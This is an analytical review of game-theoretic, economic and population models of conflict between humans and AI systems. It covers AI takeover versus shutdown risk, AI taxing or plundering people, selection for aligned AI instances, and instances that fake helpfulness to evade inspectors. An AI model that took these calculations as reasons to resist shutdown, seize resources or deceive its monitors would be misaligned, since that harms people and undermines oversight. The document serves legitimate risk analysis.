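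The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters here. That order reflects four assumptions: the winner can use what the loser would have used, war destroys resources, a side that doesn't fight back fares worse than one that does, and two attacks destroy more than one attack does. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. The game is therefore a good test of a proposed remedy but a poor way to estimate the chance of war, because the choice of payoffs already determines the result.

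On one account, the motive for attacking comes from the law, under which an AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than a replacement with an overlap of 80 percent. The company would keep the gains from replacing the system, while everyone who might help enforce the shutdown would share the risk of retaliation. Threatening punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose.

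### A right not to be deleted and a right to trade

One possible fix is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with this right, an AI would get 1500 by obeying and only 1000 from a war, so it obeys and humans get 3500.

This peace is fragile. The AI side needs more than 1000 to obey. Humans need more than 3000, because otherwise they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then attack them. The scheme can therefore work only if exploiting an obedient AI yields more than 4000 for the two sides to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack yields 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer from humans to the AI keeps the peace. Humans also give something up for as long as they honour the right, so an AI may expect them to withdraw it,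 especially if they fear its growing power and are tempted to start a preventive war.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. A buyer who already has the goods does better not to pay, unless there is a contract that lets a court make the buyer pay the debt and some of the legal costs. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side.

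A gain of 3 per trade is tiny next to the 5000 from a takeover, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while a takeover happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They write that including it would in general only raise the number of exchanges needed. This is wrong if the AI discounts heavily enough, because even endless trade can then be worth less than a takeover. Suppose a gain in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same gain now. Endless trade is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade. With one exchange a year, it could discount by no more than 0.06 percent. Peace therefore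 depends on the amount of trade per year relative to the gain from a takeover.

A low δ can reflect either impatience or a fear that trade will stop, so an AI that doubts its rights will last the year has little reason to wait for its 1,667th exchange.

Even between patient players, trade does not rule out war. If long-run trade is worth more than 5000, the best reply to a side that trades is to trade, but the best reply to a side that attacks is still to attack. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose trade because it is worth so much more to them, but for that to hold, trade must be worth a good deal more than 5000. If it is worth 6000, a side should expect to do better by trading only if it thinks the other side is at least 50 percent likely to trade. That threshold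 rises to 99.9 percent if trade is worth 5001 and falls to about 6 percent if it is worth 20,000.

Salib and Goldstein want to grant these rights early, partly to build trust. Humans could exploit a weak AI, so giving it rights would mean giving up that advantage and would be a believable sign that they intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Religious conflict is less common today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, researchers let some Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those participants became more likely to vote for peace. However, both examples involve groups of people with similar abilities, and it is much less certain that an AI would keep needing what humans have to sell.

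Rights could also backfire if an AI used its earnings to buy chips and weapons until it no longer needed to trade. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. They also suggest a "dead hand" that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI attack. Losing that production might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

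They argue that rights would not make war more likely, because in their model war is practically certain without them. The choice of game matters most here. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems would win a war 40 percent of the time, and that rights bring lasting peace in 80 percent of cases but let AI systems grow unbeatable and take over in the other 20 percent. Granting rights then cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 40 to 20 percent if war is certain without them, but raises it from 12 to 20 percent if the chance of war without them is only 30 percent.

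### Dependence, and more players and moves

Changing a single payoff may not be enough to prevent war. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI needs human workers to run power stations and chip factories, so a successful attack is worth only 2000 to it. The AI would then prefer peace, which is worth 3000. But war follows anyway, because humans would still gain 5000 by attacking an AI that held back, and an AI that knows this does better to attack too.

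If humans also depend on the AI, for instance to run hospitals and supply chains, their payoff from a successful attack might fall to 2000 as well. The game is then a stag hunt, and peace becomes possible, but only while each side still depends on the other. Once robots can maintain data centres, the AI's payoff from an attack may rise above 3000 again, and humans who expect this have a reason to attack first.

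Treating humans as one player hides differences between them. A company may depend on its best AI system to survive. If rivals are close behind, it might tolerate behaviour that would lead a government to switch the system off. A government that has built an AI into its defences might also hesitate, for fear of falling behind other states. This hesitation gives the AI less reason to strike first, but it also leaves dangerous systems running.

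The two sides also have options besides attacking or ignoring each other. Humans could hand over computing power in stages in return for inspections. An AI could make itself indispensable and store backups abroad. If both sides do better this way than by ignoring each other or attacking, the game has a peaceful equilibrium. But if people can't remove such an AI without wrecking their own economy, the peace may be closer to loss of control than to coexistence. The modeller also has to invent payoffs for these extra moves.

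### When only conflict is an equilibrium

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates what an AI would gain by removing the risk of shutdown. The AI earns *r* in each period in which it runs. As long as humans are in charge, they shut it down with probability *q* in each period. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds. A takeover costs it *C*, plus that period's earnings, and ends the risk of shutdown for good. Its gain from taking over, Δ, is the value of a takeover minus the value of cooperating:

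Δ = [−*C* + δ*r*/(1 − δ)] − *r*/(1 − δ(1 − *q*))

With *r* = 1, δ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore gains from a takeover if *C* is less than 48.75, or almost 49 periods' earnings. For a less patient AI, with δ = 0.9, *C* would have to be less than about 3.74, even if the chance of shutdown were 10 percent.

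Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If Δ is zero or more, he concludes, there is no stable peace, because humans expect the AI to attack if they trust it. If Δ is negative, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because humans may wrongly suspect that the AI would attack and shut it down.

The argument assumes that humans are just as likely to shut down an AI they trust as one they don't. If trust reduced the chance of shutdown to zero, cooperating would be worth 100 in the first example and taking over would be worth 99 − *C*, so the AI would never attack. If the AI lost 10 in the takeover (*C* = 10), a chance of shutdown below about 0.12 percent per period would be enough to prevent an attack. But to keep the chance that low, humans would have to give up most of their use of the off-switch, which is their main means of correcting the AI if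 it turns out to have bad goals.

The assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed is equally strong, since it describes an AI of high power. Suppose instead that a takeover works half the time and that humans shut the AI down for good if it fails. In the first example, an attempt is then worth 49.5 − *C*, which is less than the 50.25 from cooperating even if *C* is zero. With *C* at zero, the AI would need a chance of success above about 51 percent for an attempt to be worthwhile. So the formula gives much less reason to expect war with an AI of moderate power, whose chances are uncertain.

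### An economy in which killing is free

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a textbook exchange economy. Each consumer owns some goods and always wants more of every good. Nobody produces anything, and consumers trade at market prices until supply equals demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which can kill all the others before trading begins and take their goods, and the humans cannot respond.

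According to the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI. If the AI kills everyone, it gets all the goods in the economy. Trade only moves existing goods around, so a peaceful AI can never end up with more of anything than that. Suppose the economy contains 100 units of electricity and 100 of metal, and the AI owns 60 of each. It might end up with 80 units of electricity and 45 of metal by trading, but it gets 100 of both by killing everyone.

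The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and the author admits that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating". The model assumes that the AI can kill people without using up resources, risking failure or destroying goods. It also assumes that people produce nothing, so they are useful to the AI only as owners of things it could take. If a war destroyed half of everything, the AI in the example would end up with 50 units of each good, fewer than it started with, and would not attack. If people produced new goods every year, a patient AI might do better to let them live. A commenter on the post asked for this extension.

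The model also does not show that the AI would kill people. The AI gains by taking their goods, so it would do just as well if it took everything and left the owners alive. They would probably die anyway without food or land, but an analyst who estimates extinction separately from AI dominance cannot base the extinction estimate on this theorem.

The author mainly wants sceptics to say which assumption they reject. Some would say that AI systems could not kill everyone. The author replies that, if so, we should have strong safeguards to keep it that way. The author also doubts that AI systems would keep each other in check, because a few that all wanted to kill us could agree to split the proceeds. Others would say that developers will give AI systems safe goals. The author answers that nobody has yet specified such a goal or knows how to build it in.

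An AI that could get everything it wanted without violence would have no need to kill. The author is optimistic about building systems with such limited goals, but worries that natural selection among AI systems would favor more ambitious ones.

### Reasons for a stronger AI to hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants things that people own or produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. He first assumes that people can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

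The AI first chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI likes unpunished theft best and punished theft least, so it buys only if it expects people to punish it for stealing. Suppose that people lose 5 from a theft. If they would lose only 3 by punishing the AI, they will do it, and the AI buys. If the AI runs the hospitals and the power grid, so that people would lose 8 by punishing it, they will leave the theft unpunished, and the AI steals. Human dependence on AI therefore encourages theft here, whereas in the stag hunt it helps to keep the peace by discouraging a human attack.

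In the next case, the AI is too strong for people to punish, but it has rivals. If it takes too much, people move to a rival's territory and the AI loses their future output. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The idea resembles Charles Tiebout's theory that local governments compete for residents who can move away. Competition protects people's labour and skills, which they can take with them, better than their farmland and power stations. This protection fails if the AI systems agree not to compete.

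Thompson then removes the rivals, so that people have nowhere to go. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who stays in one place gains more by taxing people than by robbing them of everything, because he wants them to produce something for him next year. Suppose people produce 16 units a year if the AI leaves them alone, and their output falls in proportion to the tax rate. A 25 percent tax on 12 units brings in 3, a 50 percent tax on 8 units brings in 4, and a 75 percent tax on 4 units brings in 3. The AI would choose the 50 percent tax, leaving people with 4 units.

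Whether the AI prefers taxing to plunder depends on how patient it is. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *T* the tax it could collect in every period, and *s* what it can still get in each later period after plundering, when people produce little more than they need to survive. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and plundering is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good for the AI if

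δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, this becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least 0.67. If each period is a year, the AI has to value next year's goods at least two thirds as much as this year's. An AI with long-term plans could easily meet that requirement, which is why Thompson describes such conditions as surprisingly weak.

In the bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, and the AI cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so it has to pay for them before they are produced. The same inequality applies if *T* now stands for the value of the goods minus their price. The AI therefore still has to care about future deliveries, even if it cares about nothing else in humanity's future. Paying people must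 also be cheaper for the AI than forcing them to work. Human rulers have often used forced labour, and an AI that could watch everyone all the time might find it easier than they did.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is also short-sighted. But people can still do badly when the worst outcome is avoided. In the tax example, they keep a quarter of what they would otherwise have produced and can do nothing about it, so the AI would dominate them without driving them extinct. Thompson's optimism is therefore mostly about survival. People still have real power over the AI only in his first case, where punishment works.

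### If people's resources are worth more without them

The value *s* = 1 in the tax example assumes that people's land, energy and materials are almost worthless to the AI unless people work with them. But the AI might be able to cover the farmland with solar panels and run its own factories. If it could earn 5 per period this way, then *s* = 5 and the condition becomes 5δ ≥ 6. δ would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible for an AI that values later gains less than immediate ones. The table shows how the minimum δ rises with *s* when *S* = 10 and *T* = 4.

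| AI's income per period after taking everything (*s*) | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none |

With *s* = 5, the AI gets more by taking everything, both immediately and in every later period. Patience now gives it more reason to do so, because a patient AI cares more about the higher later income. The optimistic result therefore also requires that what the AI gets from people be worth more to it than what it could make from the resources that keep them alive.

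The prospect of losses in a war could still protect people. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 to the AI and taking everything is worth 55, so a war in which it would lose more than 15 is not worth fighting. If δ is 0.99, its losses would have to exceed 105 to deter it.

*s* is low at present because AI systems cannot run mines, farms and power stations without people. *s* will rise as robots improve. An AI that at first has good reason to tax people or trade with them may later have good reason to replace them.

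### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could stay valuable even if AI systems become better than people at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being faster. An AI might hire people for the same reason.

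An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers but which needs someone to maintain its servers. If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring people, because human workers do not run on chips. If energy is scarce, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy to live and are less efficient at the work.

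Whether a robot or a person is cheaper to use depends on the relative prices of chips and energy. As a made-up example, suppose a repair takes a robot one chip-hour and one kilowatt-hour, while a person needs no chips but uses three kilowatt-hours, counting food and heating. If a chip-hour is worth 10 and a kilowatt-hour is worth 1, the robot costs 11 and the person costs 3. If the prices are reversed, the robot still costs 11 but the person costs 30.

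Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. Current shortages of chip packaging and memory are consistent with this. But over a longer period, an AI could use more energy, land and materials to make more chips. Chip production would then compete with people for the things they need to live, and people would no longer be cheap to hire.

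The argument from comparative advantage also has a gap. It shows that two parties can gain more by trading than by not trading, but a strong AI would also compare trading with taking. A lawyer, for example, pays an accountant partly because she isn't allowed to take the accountant's property instead.

Even without theft, comparative advantage does not guarantee that a wage will cover the cost of staying alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars and tractors arrived, but most no longer earned the cost of their feed, and their numbers collapsed. People are in a better position because they own land, companies and power stations and could live off the income, but only if AI systems respect their property.

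### Negotiation under a shared legal system

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Mechanize, argues that AI systems with goals unlike ours would probably settle with people even if they could win a war, because war is risky and wasteful. If the law let AI systems own property and work for themselves, they could pursue their goals without fighting anyone. He therefore supports giving them legal freedoms, much as Salib and Goldstein do.

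This case does not depend on human labour staying valuable. Retired people produce little, but workers do not seize their savings, partly because the same laws protect the workers' own property. AI systems with different goals would need a way to settle disputes among themselves, and might not want to weaken a legal system that protected them too.

An example shows how strong this motive might be. Suppose ten AI systems each own 9 percent of the resources and humans own the remaining 10 percent. If the AI systems seize the human share and split it equally, each has 10 percent. But they have also shown that the strong may rob the weak, and any of them could be next. If this adds more than 10 percentage points to each system's chance of losing everything, they do better to leave humans alone. If humans instead own half of the resources and each AI system owns 5 percent, the seizure doubles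 each system's holding, and the added risk has to exceed 50 percentage points to deter it. On this logic, the law protects humans less as their share of the resources grows.

The main reply is that AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting ours. European settlers in the Americas had property laws among themselves while taking land from the people already living there, and they had little reason to fear that their own land would be taken next. If AI systems see humans as a separate class, robbing humans sets no precedent that threatens other AI systems. Copies of a single model that share one goal might not even need a legal system to settle disputes.

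Barnett's argument also does little to establish how much people would keep, and a bargain with a far stronger AI side could leave them only 1 or 2 percent. One percent of total output might still make people rich. If the economy had grown 200-fold, that share would be twice what the whole world produces today. But 1 percent of the world's farmland would not feed eight billion people with present methods, so a settlement would have to specify which resources people keep as well as how much they are worth.

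## Population models of humans and AI on a shared resource base

Most population models track changes in the size of each side, which the games described so far hold fixed. Unlike in those games, neither side chooses a move. Each side grows while it has resources to spare and shrinks when it does not. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the first models of this kind in the 1920s, and biologists later adapted them to species that compete for the same food. To apply them to people and AI systems, an analyst can count AI systems in running copies or in units of computing power.

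### Competition between two populations

The standard model has one equation for each side:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H*[1 − (*H* + α*A*)/*K*ₕ]

d*A*/d*t* = *r*ₐ*A*[1 − (*A* + β*H*)/*K*ₐ]

*H* is the number of people, *A* is the number of AI systems, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. The growth rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ apply when resources are plentiful. The carrying capacities *K*ₕ and *K*ₐ are the numbers that the resources could support without the other side. The competition coefficient α measures how much one AI system takes from people, compared with what one more person would take. If α is 0.5, two AI systems take as much from people as one more person would. β measures the effect of one person on AI systems in the same way.

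To find out who survives, imagine that AI systems already fill their capacity and only a handful of people are left. *H* is then close to 0 and *A* equals *K*ₐ, so the bracket in the first equation is 1 − α*K*ₐ/*K*ₕ. People can recover if this is positive, which means that α*K*ₐ is less than *K*ₕ. By the same reasoning, a handful of AI systems can spread among a full human population if β*K*ₕ is less than *K*ₐ. That gives four possible results:

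- If both sides can recover from small numbers, they coexist.
- If only people can, they drive out the AI systems.
- If only AI systems can, they drive out the people.
- If neither side can, the result depends on the starting point, and a side with a big enough lead wins.

The growth rates do not appear in these conditions. They affect who wins only when the result depends on the initial population sizes, because faster growth can then make up for a smaller initial population.

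Suppose, for illustration, that both capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. Each side can recover from small numbers while the other is at capacity, because 0.5 × 100 is less than 100. When the populations stop changing, both brackets are zero, so *H* + 0.5*A* = 100 and *A* + 0.5*H* = 100, which gives about 67 for each side. If AI's capacity rises to 300, perhaps because new power stations and chip factories serve only AI, a small human population can no longer recover, because 0.5 × 300 is more than 100, and humans die out. The table shows the results for AI capacities between 100 and 300.

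| AI's carrying capacity | People in the end | AI systems in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 33 | 133 |
| 190 | 7 | 187 |
| 200 or more | 0 | the full capacity |

With a capacity of 190, both sides survive indefinitely. Ecologists would call this coexistence, but an analyst focused on who holds the resources would probably call it AI dominance.

*Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (Affili, 2021) gives the simpler rule that the two sides coexist if both coefficients are below 1. This rule is correct only when the carrying capacities are equal. In the example, people die out once AI's capacity reaches 200, even though both coefficients stay at 0.5.

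The populations may also take a long time to reach their final state. If people's growth rate is 2 percent a year and there are 300 AI systems, a small human population shrinks by 1 percent a year and takes about 70 years to halve. The same equations could therefore lead to AI dominance in the long run but still have both populations present in 2050.

### Adding damage from fighting

These equations can never produce mutual destruction, because if both populations were close to zero, both brackets would be close to 1 and both populations would grow. A researcher who ran the model a million times with random inputs would find no case of mutual destruction, but only because of the choice of equations. The equations also don't include an off-switch, so loss of control cannot appear as a separate outcome.

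Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, added damage from deliberate attacks. In their version an attacker, *x*, and a defender, *y*, live off the same resources, which can support a total population of 1:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x* − *y*) − *akx*

d*y*/d*t* = ρ*y*(1 − *x* − *y*) − *ax*

Here *a* is the attacker's aggressiveness, *k* is what the attacker loses for each unit of damage it does, and ρ is the defender's growth rate divided by the attacker's. The damage depends only on the size of the attacking population, because the attacker seeks out fights instead of meeting the defender by chance.

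If both sides grow equally fast (ρ = 1), the attacker wins whenever *x*/*y* is greater than *k*, however aggressive it is. With *k* = 0.5, an attacker of size 0.2 defeats a defender of size 0.39 but loses to one of size 0.41. Against a defender of exactly 0.40, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, and if *a* is 3, losses exceed growth on both sides and both shrink toward zero.

Mutual destruction is now possible, but only from starting points exactly on a line (a curve, if the growth rates differ), and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of falling on it. The outcome is this rare partly because the equations let a population recover from any remnant, however small. Near the line, both sides can shrink a great deal before one of them recovers. Adding a minimum size below which a population can't recover, such as the number of engineers needed to run a power grid, would make a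 band of starting points around the line end in mutual destruction.

An attacker that grows faster than its opponent may need to wait before attacking. Suppose AI systems and people lose equally in a fight (*k* = 1), and AI systems grow twice as fast but start at 0.1, while people start at 0.2. An immediate all-out attack by the AI systems would fail. If they wait until both sides have reached 0.4, any all-out attack after that succeeds. Affili and colleagues prove that whenever the attacker can win, it can do so by switching at most once between low and high aggression. People in this example would have a strong reason to start a preventive war, but the model does not let the defender attack.

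### When aggression itself can spread

Evolutionary game theory models changes in behaviour as well as population size, on the assumption that more successful behaviour becomes more common. In its hawk-dove game, hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. Suppose winning the resource adds 40 points and losing a fight subtracts 100. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, so they average −30. A hawk that meets a dove gets 40 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 20 each. In a single population, the mix settles at 40 percent hawks, where both types do equally well.

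Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply this game to humans and AI and conclude that it predicts a balanced mix of strategies that depends on how harmful conflict is. That prediction requires everyone to compete with everyone else. If people compete only with AI systems, the mix is unstable. Suppose 45 percent of AI systems and 35 percent of people are hawks. Aggressive AI systems do better than peaceful ones because they meet relatively few hawks, while peaceful people do better than aggressive ones because they meet many. The gap widens until all AI systems fight and all people give way, at which point AI systems get the whole resource and the fighting stops. People would get the whole resource instead if they had started as the more aggressive side.

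### Governance as part of the system

None of these models include institutions. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) adds them to a simulation with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance (which includes social legitimacy) and the burden of conflict. In the simulation, humans and AI help each other develop, and governance limits conflict. Conflict grows when the relationship is lopsided or weakly governed.

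Two indices summarise each run. The coexistence index is high if people, AI and governance are all doing well and there is little conflict. The domination index measures how far AI has pulled ahead of people and governance.

| Run | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

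Chakraborty then varied the starting conditions, pairing each of 35 levels of AI development with each of 35 levels of governance. Of the 1,225 combinations, 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in AI domination and 7.0 percent in a state in which neither side gained much. The starting level of AI development mattered most. When it was low or moderate, most levels of governance led to coexistence, but when it was high, AI usually dominated.

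The 40.5 percent is a share of the grid, not a probability. A grid that stopped at a lower level of AI development would have contained fewer cases of domination. Chakraborty states that the simulations aim only to test whether the model behaves as the theory predicts, not to estimate real-world parameters.

Chakraborty proves that if stabilising forces such as governance outweigh the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI, the system ends in the same state wherever it starts. Chakraborty's 1,225 simulation runs ended in three different kinds of state, so the proof does not cover the simulated case.

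Excessive governance scores low partly because the index treats AI development as good in itself. A world in which people flourish and tightly control AI would score badly, even though it would count as human dominance and many people would welcome it.

### How selection could favour helpful AI

Chakraborty assumes that AI can benefit people and asks whether the relationship is stable. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection among AI systems would favour behaviour that benefits people.

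The basic unit in these population models is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. A lineage can contain both aligned instances, which spend a share *c* of their resources on a service to people, such as public health, and self-directed instances, which spend all their resources on making more copies.

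Aligned instances can survive selection only if helping people gives their lineage something that its competitors do not get. Otherwise selection should eliminate them, because they leave fewer copies, and if their work makes people healthier and richer, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing to help.

Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can favor helpful AI instances. Instances of one lineage use the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. If people then restore mainly the instances that have helped them, being helpful improves an instance's chance of being restored, even if it doesn't understand this or plan for it.

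The simplest case shows how much insurance selection favours. Let *p* now stand for the chance of a failure in any cycle, and suppose that people restore only aligned instances and that the lineage cannot restore itself. If a share *f* of its instances is aligned, its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf* in a normal cycle and to *f* in a cycle with a failure. Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so in the long run the most successful lineage is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

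*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

This is greatest when *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures happen in 2 percent of cycles and helping uses 10 percent of an instance's resources, selection favours a lineage in which 20 percent of instances are aligned. A lineage with no aligned instances grows faster until the first failure, which wipes it out.

This insurance becomes less valuable as AI systems become more reliable. If failures happened in only 0.5 percent of cycles, the favoured share would drop to 5 percent.

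### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must be

In practice people make mistakes, and AI systems may be able to restore themselves. Let *s* be people's targeting accuracy: they restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity to restore instances, divided by people's capacity. The favoured share is then

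*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the results for *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy | AI cannot restore itself | AI has 10% of people's capacity | AI has 20% of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, people must be right about 86 percent of the time for any alignment to survive, even if AI cannot restore itself at all. If people are always right, alignment still disappears once AI has a little over 20 percent of people's capacity to restore instances. At that point, AI systems would still be getting most of their help from people.

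The thresholds are this strict because people in these examples help only after a failure. They could also reward aligned instances in normal times with money, data or hardware. If the reward is a share *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours full alignment when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. When accuracy *s* is 90 percent and *c* is 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. Customers already do roughly this when they pay for useful AI products, but what is useful to them may not be good for everyone else.

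### How the advantage can disappear

A lineage could use its resources for its own backups instead of services to people. Selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. Once backups give more, the share of aligned instances that selection favours drops straight to zero.

Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can carry out only a fixed number of restorations. If the number of AI instances doubles, each can expect half as much help from them, so a lineage whose capacity was 10 percent of people's capacity per instance now has 20 percent. In the table's top row, this cuts the favoured share from 10 percent to 0.4 percent.

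Whether the loss of alignment is permanent depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations it could, because the AI population could restore half of its instances after a failure. Alignment returned briefly whenever a failure reduced the AI population, and then disappeared for good. In a second simulation, the AI population could restore only 3 in 10,000 instances. Failures kept reducing the population, and alignment returned each time. Both simulations used a 5 percent chance of failure per cycle, a 10 percent cost of helping and 98 percent targeting accuracy.

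People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking is a public good that a few pay for and everyone benefits from. Suppose 50 companies use similar AI systems, and a company that checks carefully spends 1 and gives each of the 50, including itself, a benefit of 0.1. The checking is worth 5 in total, but the company that pays for it gets back only 0.1.

In Lo and Zhao's version, people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If the benefits of checking are fully shared, people who check have fewer descendants and gradually die out, and alignment is lost as they do. If people who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can last, but only if enough people check at the start.

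The free-rider problem is real, but inheritance is an odd way to model it, because a parliament can make inspections compulsory within a year or two, long before any inherited tendency could spread. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

### Penalties that reward faking

People could also punish AI systems that do not help, by limiting how many copies may run. Lo and Zhao show that harsher punishment is not always better. In their example, helping people reduces an instance's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping to hardware outside human control reduces it by 20 percent. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten, but they never detect the pretence.

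With a 30 percent penalty, instances that really help keep 87.3 percent of their normal growth, compared with 85 percent for pretenders and 73 percent for openly self-directed instances. With a 90 percent penalty, the inspectors' mistakes reduce the honest instances' figure to 81.9 percent, and pretenders keep the most growth. Honest instances do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If inspectors were wrong only once in a hundred cases, honest instances would do best at any penalty above about 10 percent.

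A 2025 study cited by Lo and Zhao gives some experimental support for this. In the study, developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection may favour some alignment but not enough to keep people alive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down. Both effects get stronger as the number of AI instances per person rises. If they can grow without limit, people need the aligned share to be at least

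harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit and harm are the effects of one unit of each kind of activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all activity must be aligned. If the benefit is twice the harm, a third is enough. With the 20 percent from the earlier example, people would die out in either case, while AI systems went on providing them with some useful services to the end.

This result applies only if AI can outgrow the human population without human help. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so each failure does more damage to the AI population and the pressure on people eases. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI then cannot drive people to extinction. AI's dependence alone protects people here, without the planning ahead that leads Thompson's taxing AI to spare them.

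Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population can carry out more repairs. Failures happened in 10 percent of cycles, helping carried a 20 percent penalty, targeting accuracy was 98 percent, and people needed 32 percent of AI to be aligned. AI could restore half of its own instances. With these numbers, selection favours enough alignment only once people's repair capacity is about six times AI's. People start below that level and have to reach it before AI becomes too numerous.

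Two runs with the same settings ended in opposite ways. In one, five failures in the first human generation held the AI population back. The aligned share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation, and the human population kept growing without limit. The other run had only one failure in the first generation. AI multiplied faster, the human population began to shrink, and the aligned share fell to zero. Over 1,000 random sequences of failures, people won the race within ten generations in 52 percent of cases. That figure reflects luck under one set of invented inputs, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that a single run of such a model can be very misleading.

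In a third run, AI could not restore itself and targeting accuracy was 80 percent. The aligned share stayed at 20 percent, too low for the human population to keep growing. The human population fell, and the AI population then collapsed for lack of repairs. The human population recovered, and the AI population started to grow again.

### A sweep of 400,000 combinations

To see how often selection would favour enough alignment, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs. They assumed that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no rewards in normal times. The other inputs came from these ranges:

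| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of failure per cycle | 0.1% to 5% |
| Cost of helping people | 2% to 50% |
| Chance that people restore an instance they judge to be aligned | 50% to 100% |
| Chance of misjudging an instance | 0% to 30% |
| Aligned share that people need | 10% to 90% |

Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 percent of the combinations and as much as people need in 2.4 percent. The latter figure rose to between 5.5 and 20.1 percent with a more favourable range for failures, targeting, cost or the share that people need, and to 99.7 percent with favourable ranges for all four. A reward in normal times worth 20 percent of an instance's output alone raised it from 2.4 to 36.4 percent.

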